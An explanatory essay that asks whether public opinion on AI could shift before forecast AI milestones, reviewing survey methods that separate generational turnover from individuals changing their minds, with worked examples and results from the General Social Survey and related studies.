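# Can Public Opinion on AI Change Quickly? Generational Turnover, Persuasion and Events

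## What would it mean for opinion on AI to change fast enough?

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) is the spread of views that a country's people hold about the technology, including whether they welcome or fear it, what they want governments to do about it, and how much they care. Pollsters measure it by surveying samples of the public, often a thousand adults or more, and report the answers as percentages. These percentages can change between surveys because people change their minds, but also because older adults die and younger ones come of age. A country's opinion can therefore shift a long way even if nobody changes their mind.

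Suppose a village has ten adults, and each is asked whether AI does more good than harm. The four oldest say no. Of the six younger adults, four say yes and two say no, so 40% of the village takes the favourable view. Thirty years later, the four oldest have died and four children have grown up, three of whom say yes. The favourable share has risen to 70%, even though everyone who was asked both times gave the same answer.

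A neighbouring village starts from the same 40%. Nobody there dies, but three of the six people who said no switch to yes, perhaps within a single year. That village also ends at 70%, so a pollster who sees only the totals cannot tell the two histories apart. The two processes can also cancel each other out. If three of the survivors who had said yes in the first village had turned against AI during those thirty years, the total would have stayed at 40%, even though seven of the original ten had died or switched.

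In *Where does social change come from?*, the sociologist Firebaugh (1992) objected that many discussions of opinion ignore "the possibility that public opinion changes because publics change". He developed a way to separate the effect of people entering and leaving the population from the effect of individuals changing their minds, using surveys that put the same question to a fresh sample of the public each time. He applied it to American attitudes to gender roles between 1972 and 1988 and found that both effects contributed substantially to the move away from traditional views. Population turnover contributed steadily, while the contribution from individuals changing their minds was erratic from one survey to the next. If that pattern holds for AI, a quick change in opinion would have to come mostly from individuals changing their minds.

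The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* describes a shift in opinion that came almost entirely from generational turnover. In 1972, 42% of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries. By 2019, a quarter did. People born before 1928 made up 49% of the 1972 sample, and 55% of them favoured the ban, so they accounted for about 27 of the 42 points. None were in the 2019 sample. Within each group of birth years, views were almost identical to those of 47 years before.

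### How opinion moves

Demographers call people born in the same year or span of years a cohort. Generational turnover, or cohort replacement, is the change in public opinion that occurs as older cohorts die and younger ones replace them. Within-cohort change is the change in a cohort's average view between one survey and a later one. Opinion on the library ban changed through turnover, while opinion on same-sex marriage changed in both ways. The Economist found that support for same-sex marriage had risen by about 30 points within each generation since 2004, and turnover raised it further.

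Opinion within a cohort can change through an age effect, which comes with growing older, or a period effect, which comes from events or conditions that affect everyone at one time, such as a war or a recession. Forecasts that rely on the young depend on whether their views are an age effect. If 25-year-olds like AI more than 70-year-olds do because of their age, they will like it less as they get older, the next 25-year-olds will like it as much as they did, and generational turnover will not change the national figure. If the young instead keep their view for life, the figure will rise each year as older people die and younger people turn 18. A single survey cannot distinguish between these two cases. In the library case, opinion within cohorts barely changed in 47 years, so the gap between young and old in 1972 reflected their birth years rather than their ages.

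Generational turnover changes public opinion without anyone trying to. Every other way of changing it involves changing the views of people already in the population.

Deliberate persuasion, through advertisements, campaigns, articles and conversations designed to change minds, is the most obvious way opinion could change. How many people it reaches depends on money and effort, and people may gradually return to their earlier views once the campaign stops.

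A party cue is a signal from party leaders that supporters use to form or change their own view. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, gave a possible example after winning re-election on November 3, 2026. According to a caption that the news site Nextgov ran with *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), he used his victory speech to attack the "titans of Silicon Valley" for digging bunkers while warning that their own AI risks human extinction. Such a line is a cue only if supporters hear it and take it for their party's position. A cue can reach millions of people in days, but it may push the other party's supporters the opposite way.

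Events and direct experience, such as an accident, a round of layoffs or a chatbot that turns out to be useful at work, can also change everybody's opinion at once, though nobody can schedule them. They may move the public less than they move specialists. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked the same panel of people how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 10 is an effect comparable to the rise of humans. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and that of superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, despite nine months of rapid progress in AI. However, the question was about the size of AI's effect,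 and people may change how much they like a technology faster than they change their estimate of its importance.

### The deadline

Whether opinion changes fast enough depends on the deadline. Support for the library ban fell about 17 points in 47 years. A 17-point change in ten years would be quick by comparison, but still too slow for someone whose deadline is three years away.

Many of the people who care most about opinion on AI want it to change before AI systems can do most of what human experts do. Forecasts of when that will happen moved abruptly earlier in November 2026. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the company Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Days later the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*,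 published revised dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" sometime in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their forecast assumes that nobody substantially slows development on purpose, though they urge companies and governments to do so.

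Three months earlier, the same group had given later dates for an easier milestone, the full automation of coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the three forecasters' medians (the date by which each thought it as likely as not to have happened) as November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Lifland gave it a 10% chance of happening by June 2027 and a 90% chance by 2070. It is hard to plan a campaign around a deadline that can move by a year or more because of one report.

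Other writers accept much of the evidence but reject the conclusion. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR measured only the automation of AI research. AI that beats experts in every field may have to wait for data that companies must collect outside AI research, and METR's findings don't show how long that will take. Tadepalli also doubts that AI tools explain most of the acceleration, since Anthropic has probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments too. The staff polls also look inflated. Tadepalli calculates that if AI really made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI's researchers were asked how much headcount or computing power they would trade for current models over older ones, their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

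Mowshowitz (2026) surveys the revised forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time* and takes a position between them. Mowshowitz considers a superhuman AI researcher somewhat less likely than not in 2027, but would be surprised if there were still none at the end of 2028, provided nobody slows down. Mowshowitz also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at nearly everything, by 2030.

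Larger groups give later dates. In July 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, was November 2030. That forecast had moved quickly. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded even odds by 2033 as of February 2026. The Metaculus definition requires some skill with robots and does not cover long, independent projects, so it does not match the white-collar milestone well.

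The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a stricter test. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The overall chance by 2039 is therefore only about one in five.

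The 2050 figure is probably too late. The panel answered before the METR report, and its members' median forecasts for the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 were 3.4 and 3.5 hours. One model had already reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed in May. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that they underestimated progress almost everywhere. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. That record does not show how much earlier the 2050 forecast should be, though, and people who underestimate progress on benchmarks could still be right about a distant bottleneck.

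Mowshowitz distinguishes the arrival of a capability from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things play out. The point of no return may be the date that matters, and public opinion has to change months or years before it, because legislatures need that long to turn majority opinion into law.

Elections supply firmer dates. Americans choose a president, the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate on November 7, 2028, and vote for Congress again in November 2030. Three horizons, counted from the end of 2026, cover most of these dates:

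- Two years, to the end of 2028, takes in the AI Futures Project's forecast and the next presidential election.
- Five years, to the end of 2031, takes in the Metaculus median, Patel's date and the 2030 congressional elections.
- Ten years, to the end of 2036, still stops short of the year by which the Forecasting Research Institute's experts see even a 25% chance of AGI.

### Which way, and opinion about what

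Whether opinion changes fast enough depends on which direction a group wants it to move, as well as on the deadline. Some groups want a warier public. ControlAI, a campaign group, publishes warnings for general readers, such as Bilge (2026), *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, which cites a press report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous. The AI Futures Project wants a pause, which would be easier to win with voters' support. On the other side, companies that sell AI need willing customers and towns that will accept data centres, and governments that hope for economic growth want people to adopt AI.

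Expertise does not settle which side is right, because experts disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years, against 42.0% of the public. Someone who trusts those experts might want the public to become more optimistic. Lifland and colleagues, who are also specialists, think the public has far too little time to become worried. A group that likes opinion where it is would see rapid change as a threat and want to know how long the present balance can last.

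"Opinion" can also mean several things. The loosest is a general feeling about AI, which can hide differing views about its particular effects. In a public that was lukewarm about AI overall, 48.6% thought it would make people better at solving problems, while 66.7% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. It is hard to say when general feeling has changed enough, because no particular level of it triggers anything.

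Support for a particular policy is easier to define and measure than general feeling about AI. A referendum usually needs more than half the votes, and a pollster can ask directly about a licensing law or a pause in AI development. But the two are only loosely related. A person can enjoy using a chatbot and want strict rules for the company that built it, or dislike the technology and still oppose a ban.

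Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, and it can change without anyone switching sides. Suppose seven of the ten villagers favour a licensing law, but none of them mentions AI when a candidate asks what will decide their vote. Two years later the same seven favour it, and four of them bring it up first. Support is unchanged, but the candidate now has a reason to act. Two years may therefore be plenty for a policy that already has majority support, since voters only have to start caring about it. If most voters oppose the policy, its supporters first have to change some of their minds or wait for new voters to replace them.

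## How do researchers separate turnover from changed minds?

Researchers can use repeated surveys to track a cohort, such as people born in the same year, even though pollsters interview a new sample each time and so can't see whether any one person changed their mind. For example, researchers can compare people born in 1960 who were interviewed in 2000, at age 40, with others born that year who were interviewed in 2020, at age 60. If the two samples answer differently, opinion probably changed within the cohort. If every cohort answers as it did before but the national figure has changed, the mix of cohorts must have changed. Researchers call splitting a change in public opinion into these two parts a decomposition.

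The simplest calculation needs only two birth groups. Suppose that in 2000 people born before 1960 make up 60% of a country's adults, and 30% of them favour some policy, against 50% of those born later. Overall support is 38%. By 2020 the older group has shrunk to 30% of adults and support has risen by ten points in both groups, so overall support is 54%. Ten points of the 16-point rise are within-cohort change. The other six are turnover, because the later-born group, which is 20 points more favourable, has grown from 40% to 70% of adults.

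The weakness is the crude grouping. In 2020, "born in 1960 or later" includes everyone who came of age after the first survey. If those newcomers are keener than the rest of the group, part of its ten-point rise comes from turnover.

### The linear method

Firebaugh adapted calculations of this kind in 1992. Three years earlier he had published a version that avoids grouping altogether by treating birth year as a number. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied that version to 45 years of American surveys. It has four steps:

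1. Pool the interviews from all the surveys. Record each person's survey year, birth year and answer, with 100 for yes and 0 for no, so that the results come out in percentage points.
2. Fit the equation opinion = a + b × survey year + c × birth year. A regression, the standard statistical tool for this, finds the values of a, b and c that bring the equation closest to the real answers.
3. Multiply b by the number of years between the first and last survey. This is within-cohort change.
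4. Multiply c by the rise in the average birth year of the people surveyed. This is turnover.

The number b is the yearly change in opinion among people born in the same year. The number c is the difference in opinion, within any one survey, between people born a year apart.

Suppose opinion rises by 0.8 points a year within cohorts (b) and by 0.4 points with each later birth year (c). Over 20 years of surveys, the average birth year rises by 13. Within-cohort change is then 0.8 × 20 = 16 points and turnover is 0.4 × 13 = 5.2 points, so turnover accounts for about a quarter of the 21.2-point total.

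The average birth year rose by 13 rather than 20 because the average adult in this imaginary population is seven years older at the end than at the start. The United States has aged more slowly. Kranjac and Wagmiller's figures imply that the average birth year of surveyed adults rose by about 41 years between 1973 and 2018. At that pace, turnover in the example would have added 7.4 points. Turnover can't add much more than c points a year unless the population gets younger.

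*A Rough and Ready Approach to Aging and Cohort Replacement* (Davis, 2010) provides a good check on the method. The General Social Survey (GSS), which has surveyed American adults since 1972, asks people whether they lived on a farm at 16. No adult can change that fact, so within-cohort change should be zero and turnover should explain the whole decline in the share who say yes. In nearly 40,000 interviews from 1975 to 2008, within-cohort change (b) was 0.01 points a year, while c was about half a point lower for each later birth year.

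### When the two parts oppose each other

b and c can have opposite signs. As older people leave the population, the survivors may move away from the newcomers' view. If turnover adds 5.2 points, as in the example, but opinion within cohorts falls by 3 points, the total rises by 2.2 points and turnover accounts for 236% of the change. If opinion within cohorts falls by 8 points instead, the total falls by 2.8 points and turnover's share is −186%. A share above 100% means that turnover outweighed an opposing change within cohorts, while a negative share means that the total moved in the opposite direction from turnover's effect.

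These percentages are correct but tell readers very little, because they can become arbitrarily large when the total change is small. It is better to report turnover and within-cohort change in percentage points. Kranjac and Wagmiller's results for 1973 to 1991 show this problem. The share of Americans who saw nothing wrong in same-sex relations rose by 3.5 points, and the decomposition attributes 4.8 points to turnover (137%) and −4.6 to within-cohort change (−131%). The two parts add up to 0.2 points, not 3.5, because the fitted equation does not pass exactly through each year's average. When the total change is small, that error can be larger than the change itself.

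The national trend can also mislead when turnover and changed minds push opinion in opposite directions. Over the decades, Americans have become less opposed to letting doctors end the life of an incurable patient who asks for it. Downey (2026) split the GSS answers into cohort and period effects, using a more flexible model than the linear one. More than 40% of the earliest cohorts are opposed, compared with 20% of those born in 2006, and this difference between cohorts accounts for the entire national decline. With turnover removed, opposition has generally risen since 1990, as people on balance became more opposed.

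### The age-period-cohort problem

The linear method has no term for age, and simply adding one does not work. A person's age is the survey year minus their birth year, so any two of these numbers determine the third. Vaisey (2023) writes in *Cohorts and Cultural Change* that researchers have only two "real" variables to estimate three effects.

A single survey cannot show whether young people will keep their views. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* gives the example of younger Americans, who in January 2020 were more likely than older Americans to want the government to do more to solve problems.

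The algebra is short. Let A be the yearly effect of growing older, P the yearly effect of events and conditions, and C the effect of being born a year later. Then:

opinion = a + A × age + P × survey year + C × birth year

Replace age with survey year minus birth year and collect the terms:

opinion = a + (A + P) × survey year + (C − A) × birth year

So b equals A + P, and c equals C − A. A researcher who knows b and c has two equations for three unknowns, so infinitely many solutions fit. Davis worked through all six ways of using one of the three variables as a predictor while holding another constant, and found that each estimate mixes two effects.

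In the worked example, b was 0.8 and c was 0.4. The table gives three of the solutions, which all match the survey answers equally well. The last column gives the change over the next 20 years if the period effect stops, the average birth year again rises by 13, and the average age again rises by 7.

| Assumption | Ageing (A) | Period (P) | Cohort (C) | Next 20 years without a period effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
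| Ageing has no effect | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | +5.2 points |
| Birth year has no effect | −0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | −2.8 points |
| Events have no effect | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | +21.2 points |

If all three effects continue unchanged, every row gives the same forecast, another 21.2 points. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, note that straight-line forecasts avoid the problem for this reason. The rows give different forecasts once one of the effects changes, which is when a forecaster most needs to know which row is true.

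Ageing alone can also make the linear method report turnover and within-cohort change that cancel each other out. If people cool towards a technology by 0.3 points with each year of age, no event ever moves them, and the country's average age stays the same, then national support stays flat. Over 20 years, though, the method shows turnover raising support by six points and within-cohort change lowering it by six. The American results for 1973 to 1991 look much like this. They fit a public that became less accepting of same-sex relations with age, but they fit equally well a succession of more accepting cohorts in a period that made everyone less accepting.

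Willard Rodgers made this objection to Firebaugh's method in 1990. Firebaugh (1997) accepted it in *Analyzing repeated surveys*, warning readers that the difference between cohorts could reflect age as well as birth year. The decomposition is still valid as an account of past change, because the departure of the old moved the total by about the amount the method gives, whatever made them differ from the young. But it is risky to assume that turnover will keep moving the total in the same way, since that depends on the young keeping their views.

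### Ways of living with the problem

Every estimate of all three effects depends on an assumption from outside the surveys, and some researchers make one without noticing. Fosse and Winship found that the popular hierarchical age-period-cohort model, which appears to estimate all three effects at once, generally pushes the overall trend across cohorts to about zero, whatever the subject. When they applied it to the GSS question on whether most people can be trusted, they found no overall trend across cohorts. Downey's model, which has no separate age effect, estimates that trust fell about 30 points across 60 years of births, with almost no period effect. Both analyses use the GSS, so the difference comes mainly from the assumptions.

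Fosse and Winship count Firebaugh's method among those that drop one variable, in this case age. They think the assumption that the dropped variable has no effect is usually stronger than it needs to be, and that researchers can partly test it. Researchers can't separate the straight-line parts of the age, period and cohort effects, but they can detect curves. If support for something rises until age 45 and falls afterwards, the bend shows up in the data, and a researcher who finds one knows that age matters.

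Fosse and Winship propose assuming less and accepting a range. In the worked example, suppose a researcher assumes only that ageing does not make people like the technology more. Then A is zero or negative, so P is at least 0.8 and C is at most 0.4. If the researcher also assumes that later cohorts are no less favourable than earlier ones, P must lie between 0.8 and 1.2 and C between 0 and 0.4. The forecast without a period effect then lies between −2.8 and +5.2 points, a wide range that still rules out the 21-point rise in the table's last row. Ranges can be narrower in real cases. Fosse and Winship studied American homicide rates on the assumption that age raises the risk during adolescence and lowers it after young adulthood, and got narrow ranges for period and cohort. They then assumed that the period effect did not fall during the crack epidemic of the late 1980s, which reduced the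 ranges almost to single numbers.

Fosse and Winship (2023), in *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis*, go further and give up on separating the three effects. They describe how each cohort changes as it ages and how successive cohorts differ at the same age, which requires no added assumption. In the worked example, each cohort gains 0.8 points a year, and 30-year-olds in the last survey are 24 points more favourable than 30-year-olds were 20 years before. They advise against regressions on survey year and birth year alone, including Firebaugh's, because c compares old and young people at one moment instead of comparing generations at the same age. This is good advice for studying how generations differ, but it is less helpful for working out whether turnover or changed minds moved the total, because the 24-point gap mixes cohort and period effects.

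Morgan (2023) wants researchers to keep modelling turnover but to put more work into period effects, using models built for particular cases. These models would use counterfactual reasoning, which means estimating what opinion would have been without some event or condition. Morgan tries the idea on two GSS subjects, public spending on drug rehabilitation and the value adults place on obedience in children. The approach also allows an event to affect people of different ages by different amounts, whereas the linear method assumes a single b for every cohort. Studies of opinion on AI seem likely to need this, because a chatbot that reorganises office work will probably change the minds of 30-year-olds more than those of pensioners. The drawback is that researchers have to name the cause in advance and defend a guess about what opinion would have been without it.

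### What within-cohort change contains

Even if ageing had no effect, within-cohort change would not be due to persuasion alone. It also includes the effects of events, prices, employers and personal experience on people's views, and some shifts that occur without anyone changing their mind.

Deaths can change a cohort's level of support even if nobody changes their mind. Take 1,000 people aged 70, half of whom like AI. Suppose the ones who like it are richer and healthier, so that 350 of them are alive 15 years later, against 250 of the others. Support within the cohort has risen from 50% to 58%. Immigration can have the same effect. Suppose 40% of a cohort favours a policy, as do 60% of immigrants born in the same years. If the immigrants come to make up a fifth of the cohort, its support rises to 44%. Answers to Davis's farm question suggest that such changes in the makeup of cohorts were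 small in the United States between 1975 and 2008, at least for that trait. They could be larger for an attitude linked to income or education, since both affect how long people live.

The kinds of people who agree to answer surveys may also change. *Assessing Trends and Decomposing Change* (Gummer, 2019) compared the American and German general social surveys from 1980 to 2012 and found that nonresponse distorted their mix of cohorts only slightly, and by a fairly steady amount. That is reassuring for estimates of turnover, which depend on the mix, but less so for estimates of opinion within cohorts, because people interested in a subject may be more willing to answer questions about it.

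Sampling error causes more trouble over short spans. Two polls of 1,000 people can easily differ by four points by chance. Turnover in the worked example shifts opinion by only about a quarter of a point a year, so sampling error would hide it in two polls taken two years apart. Most of the chance variation also ends up in the within-cohort part, because the average birth year changes predictably and c is estimated from all the interviews together. Some of the erratic movement that Firebaugh found in individual change on gender roles may therefore have been noise. Researchers need many surveys, or a long span between them, to distinguish a small b from chance.

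Changes of mind in opposite directions also cancel out in a repeated survey. If a tenth of a cohort turns against AI while another tenth turns in its favour, the cohort's net change is zero, though a fifth of its members have changed their minds. A repeated survey can't show whether individuals keep their new views. That requires a panel survey, which questions the same people more than once. Vaisey and Kiley used panel data on more than 500 GSS questions to test whether changed answers last.

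## How much of past attitude change came from turnover?

Panel surveys are expensive and usually short, so most estimates of turnover's effect come from repeated surveys, especially the GSS. Davis compared 178 GSS variables from 1975 to 2008 and concluded that turnover was by far the strongest driver of change.

The conclusion is limited because Davis's method can't show how much events matter. For each variable, Davis estimated how much answers varied with birth year among people of the same age, and how much they varied with age among people born in the same year. Events contribute to both estimates, so subtracting one from the other shows only whether birth year or age matters more. Many of the 178 variables also aren't opinions. Some, such as parents' schooling, can't change during adulthood, so turnover was bound to matter more for them.

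The results for attitudes still favoured turnover over ageing. Davis set aside 61 variables that had little connection with age, birth year or survey year. The other 117 included 34 attitudes, and 16 of those depended clearly more on birth year than on age. Only one, approval of sex between young teenagers, depended clearly more on age. For the remaining 17, neither was clearly stronger, which is also what Davis would have found for an attitude that only events had changed. Even if ageing had strongly affected attitudes, it would have shifted the national figures little in those years, because the average age of American adults barely changed.

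### Counting across many questions

Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, examined a broader set of questions, taking every GSS question asked at least four times over twenty years or more. For the resulting 283 variables, covering 1972 to 2018, he measured how well birth cohort and survey year each predicted answers once the other was known. Cohort was the better predictor for 195 of the 283 (69%), and for 23 of the 25 that changed most.

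Cohort can predict attitudes well even when turnover changes them slowly, though. Birth years in the GSS span more than a century, so cohort can predict answers well within a single survey, but the average birth year rises by less than a year each year. For marijuana legalisation, survey year scored 0.19 and cohort 0.18 on a scale from 0 (no predictive power) to 1 (perfect prediction). But support rose from 17% in 1987 to 67% in 2018, and Hout found that people born after the 1950s differed little from those born in 1954, half of whom already favoured legalisation in 1973. If everyone had held the views that the 1954 cohort held in 1973, support would have reached only 50%, so much of the rise must have come from people changing their minds.

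Hout's results also show how turnover can stop changing public opinion. In the early 1970s, 62% of Americans born before 1915 thought premarital sex was always wrong, while 51% of the 1954 cohort thought it was not wrong at all. Each cohort more or less kept its view, so national opinion shifted as the oldest people died. But cohorts born after 1954 were no more permissive than the 1954 cohort. Once everyone born before the war has died, turnover will no longer shift opinion on premarital sex unless the newest adults start to differ from their parents.

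Attitudes to military spending, by contrast, changed too quickly for turnover to explain. Each new cohort was slightly less keen on it than the one before, so turnover gradually lowered support throughout. Yet the share of Americans who thought the country spent too little on defence rose from 11% as the Vietnam War wound down to 60% in 1980, less than a decade later, and fell again in the mid-1980s.

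A decomposition is better for comparing actual movement. In *Testing the Demographic Theory of Attitude Change*, Davis (1998) combined most of 47 GSS attitudes into nine scales and applied the linear method to these scales and one separate question for 1972 to 1996. The table gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. On a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, 0.1 standard deviations is five percentage points.

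| Subject, and the direction that counts as positive | Within-cohort change | Turnover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family: wider roles for women, fewer children, easier divorce | +0.59 | +0.35 | +0.95 |
| Race: white support for equality and integration | +0.15 | +0.31 | +0.46 |
| Older parents living with their grown children: a good idea | +0.18 | +0.25 | +0.43 |
| Free speech: keeping controversial books in libraries | −0.02 | +0.30 | +0.28 |
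| Crime, party and ideology: more conservative | +0.34 | −0.07 | +0.27 |
| Public services: spend more | +0.17 | +0.09 | +0.26 |
| Religion: less orthodox | +0.03 | +0.20 | +0.23 |
| Work: commitment and meaning over other rewards | +0.01 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Sexual morality: more permissive | −0.24 | +0.25 | +0.01 |
| Morale: happier and more trusting | −0.03 | −0.16 | −0.19 |

Turnover was the larger part of the change in seven of the ten subjects, and it supplied a little over half of all movement when we add up changes regardless of direction. The usual summary, that turnover accounts for most past attitude change, is therefore roughly right for the United States in this period, but by a smaller margin than the counts of variables suggest.

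The relative importance of turnover and changed minds also depends on the subject. The largest shift, on the family, came mostly from people changing their minds, as did the conservative shift on crime and party. Turnover's contribution varied less across subjects. It never exceeded 0.35 standard deviations over 24 years and was typically about 0.23, or at most about five percentage points a decade on an evenly split yes-or-no question. On sexual morality, turnover and changed minds each moved opinion by about a quarter of a standard deviation in opposite directions, so overall opinion hardly changed.

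### Why the cohorts differed

In 1998, Davis mainly wanted to find out how much attitude change came from changes in the makeup of the population. Between 1972 and 1996, the share of Americans whose mothers had worked for pay after marriage rose by 22.4 points. People with such mothers were 12.4 points more likely to approve of married women working. Multiplying the two figures attributes 2.8 points of the 16.6-point rise in approval, about a sixth, to the increase in working mothers.

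Davis repeated this for twenty characteristics and all 47 attitudes, and found that the strongest characteristic for each attitude could typically account for about a third of its change. That third is the share due to one trait, usually a person's schooling or their parents' schooling, rather than the share due to turnover. This estimate is biased upward because Davis picked the best of twenty candidates each time. The typical attitude moved by only about seven points in 24 years, so a third of the change was a little over two points.

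Schooling helps explain why turnover changed attitudes. On free speech, Davis's five strongest characteristics accounted for the entire change, and most of that came from the two kinds of schooling. The growing share of Americans with some college education contributed about seven points to the 12-point rise in the share who would leave a communist's book in the library. In the library case, then, older people were less tolerant partly because they had left school earlier, and better-schooled people replaced them. If the change from turnover depends on a trait like schooling, it slows when the trait stops spreading.

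Hout's study suggests the opposite. Adjusting for schooling, sex, ethnicity, immigration and place of residence barely changed his results. Part of the disagreement may come from parents' schooling, which Hout left out and Davis found to be the most powerful trait.

### Outside the United States

The GSS covers one country. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, used 56 questions from the World Values Survey, which uses the same questions in many countries. They chose eight countries with long records between 1981 and 2020: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Sweden and the United States.

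For each question and country, one model uses only a person's cohort to explain their view, and a second also lets each cohort's view drift in a straight line over time. The variation explained by the first model divided by the variation explained by the second gives a number between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means that drift within cohorts explains almost no additional variation.

Opinion on most questions hardly changed in four decades. To find out what distinguished the questions on which opinion changed through turnover, Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey recruited 802 people online from the same countries and asked how hard most people in their country would find it to discuss each question. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide ranked among the hardest in most countries. Opinion changed no more on the harder topics than on the easier ones, but where it did change, turnover accounted for more of the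 change. The effect was modest, with topics one standard deviation more sensitive scoring about 0.15 higher on the 0-to-1 measure.

The two researchers suggest that people may hold their views on such matters too deeply to revise them, or may seldom hear what others think, but their data can't show which explanation is right. The opposite pattern, change within cohorts, appeared mostly in questions about raising children and confidence in institutions. In Argentina, confidence in the courts shifted within cohorts around the time of the trials of the military dictatorship, and in Japan, confidence in the armed forces shifted within cohorts as the government restructured them. One weakness, shared with Hout's study, is that the study measures how well cohort predicts answers. It also leaves out India, China and every country with a Muslim majority.

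### Gender roles

Researchers have done the most decompositions on gender roles, and the results depend a good deal on the years and the questions. Firebaugh found that both turnover and change within cohorts contributed substantially between 1972 and 1988. Cotter, Hermsen and Vanneman (2011), in *The End of the Gender Revolution?*, attributed about half of the rise in egalitarian views between 1974 and 1994 to turnover. In Davis's table, turnover accounts for a smaller share of the change on the family scale, 37%, but that scale also includes divorce law and the ideal number of children.

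The rise stopped after the mid-1990s. Cotter and colleagues report that neither differences between cohorts nor structural changes in American society account well for the trend since then. Hout found that each cohort up to those born in 1966 rejected the idea of the male breadwinner more firmly than the last, but the cohorts born over the next thirty years all held much the same view.

That alone would slow turnover but not stop it, because the least egalitarian Americans were still dying. The national figure stayed flat, so some people must have been becoming less egalitarian. Hout found that egalitarian views within cohorts stalled or declined a little, then rose again to their highest level in the 2010s. A projection of the 1974 to 1994 trend would have been wrong for about fifteen years, even though turnover continued in the expected direction.

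*Beyond the Stalled Gender Revolution* uses GSS interviews with 45,125 people between 1977 and 2016 to explain why opinion differed between cohorts and why it changed over time. Changes in people's individual characteristics account for almost 78% of the differences between cohorts, but only 32% of the change over time. Changes in society as a whole account for another 60% of the change over time.

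Scarborough, Fessenden and Sin (2021) found in *Convergence or Divergence?* that each younger generation was more supportive of working mothers than the one before it, but that Baby Boomers were slightly more supportive of women's leadership than Generation X and Millennials were. Turnover can raise support for one part of an agenda while lowering support for another, so a single figure for "gender attitudes" hides the difference.

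### Do changed answers last?

When people change their answers, they may keep the new answer in later surveys (a lasting change) or return to the earlier one (a temporary change). Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested which kind of change was more common on 183 GSS items. From 2006 to 2014, the GSS ran three panels, interviewing the adults in each one three times over four years.

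Kiley and Vaisey set out two models of how a person arrives at an answer. In the first, which they call active updating, people start from what they said last time and add whatever has influenced them since:

answer now = previous answer + new influences

The new answer becomes the starting point for the next one, so a change stays until something else moves it. In the other model, settled dispositions, each person has a fixed underlying view, and the influences of the moment push the answer away from it only briefly:

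answer now = settled view + passing influences

Two interviews can't distinguish these. Suppose someone rates a policy 2 out of 7 in 2006 and 6 in 2008. That might be a real conversion, a bad week or a misread question. The models disagree about 2010. Under active updating, the best guess is 6, and the 2006 answer is irrelevant. Under settled dispositions, the two earlier answers are equally good clues to the person's real view, so the best guess is their average, 4. Kiley and Vaisey therefore fitted one equation that contains both possibilities:

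third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

φ (phi) is the weight on the more recent answer. It is 0.5 if people have settled dispositions, and rises towards 1 as lasting change becomes more common. β (beta) measures how consistent people's answers are. It is zero if people answer at random, because their earlier answers then don't help predict later ones. The constant α (alpha) raises or lowers the prediction for everyone by the same amount.

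Kiley and Vaisey could not distinguish φ from 0.5 for 75 of the 183 items, about 40%. Most of the other estimates were also low, and more than half of all 183 fell between 0.5 and 0.6. Most of the apparent changes of mind in these panels reflected temporary change or error, and the method can't separate the two.

In one of Kiley and Vaisey's examples, whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape, φ was 0.62, higher than for three quarters of the items. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer in the second interview. If none of them had really changed their minds, about half, or 129, should have repeated the new answer in the third interview by chance, but 147 did. They count the 18 extra people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

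That count is probably too low, because about half of the people who changed for good would have repeated the new answer even without lasting change. If people who changed for good always gave the new answer and the rest of the 257 split evenly, 37 people must have changed for good to produce the 147 repeats (37 plus half of the other 220). That is still only 1.6% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey estimated lasting change in less than 1% of people on most items and in no more than 5% on any item, and doubling those figures would not overturn the finding.

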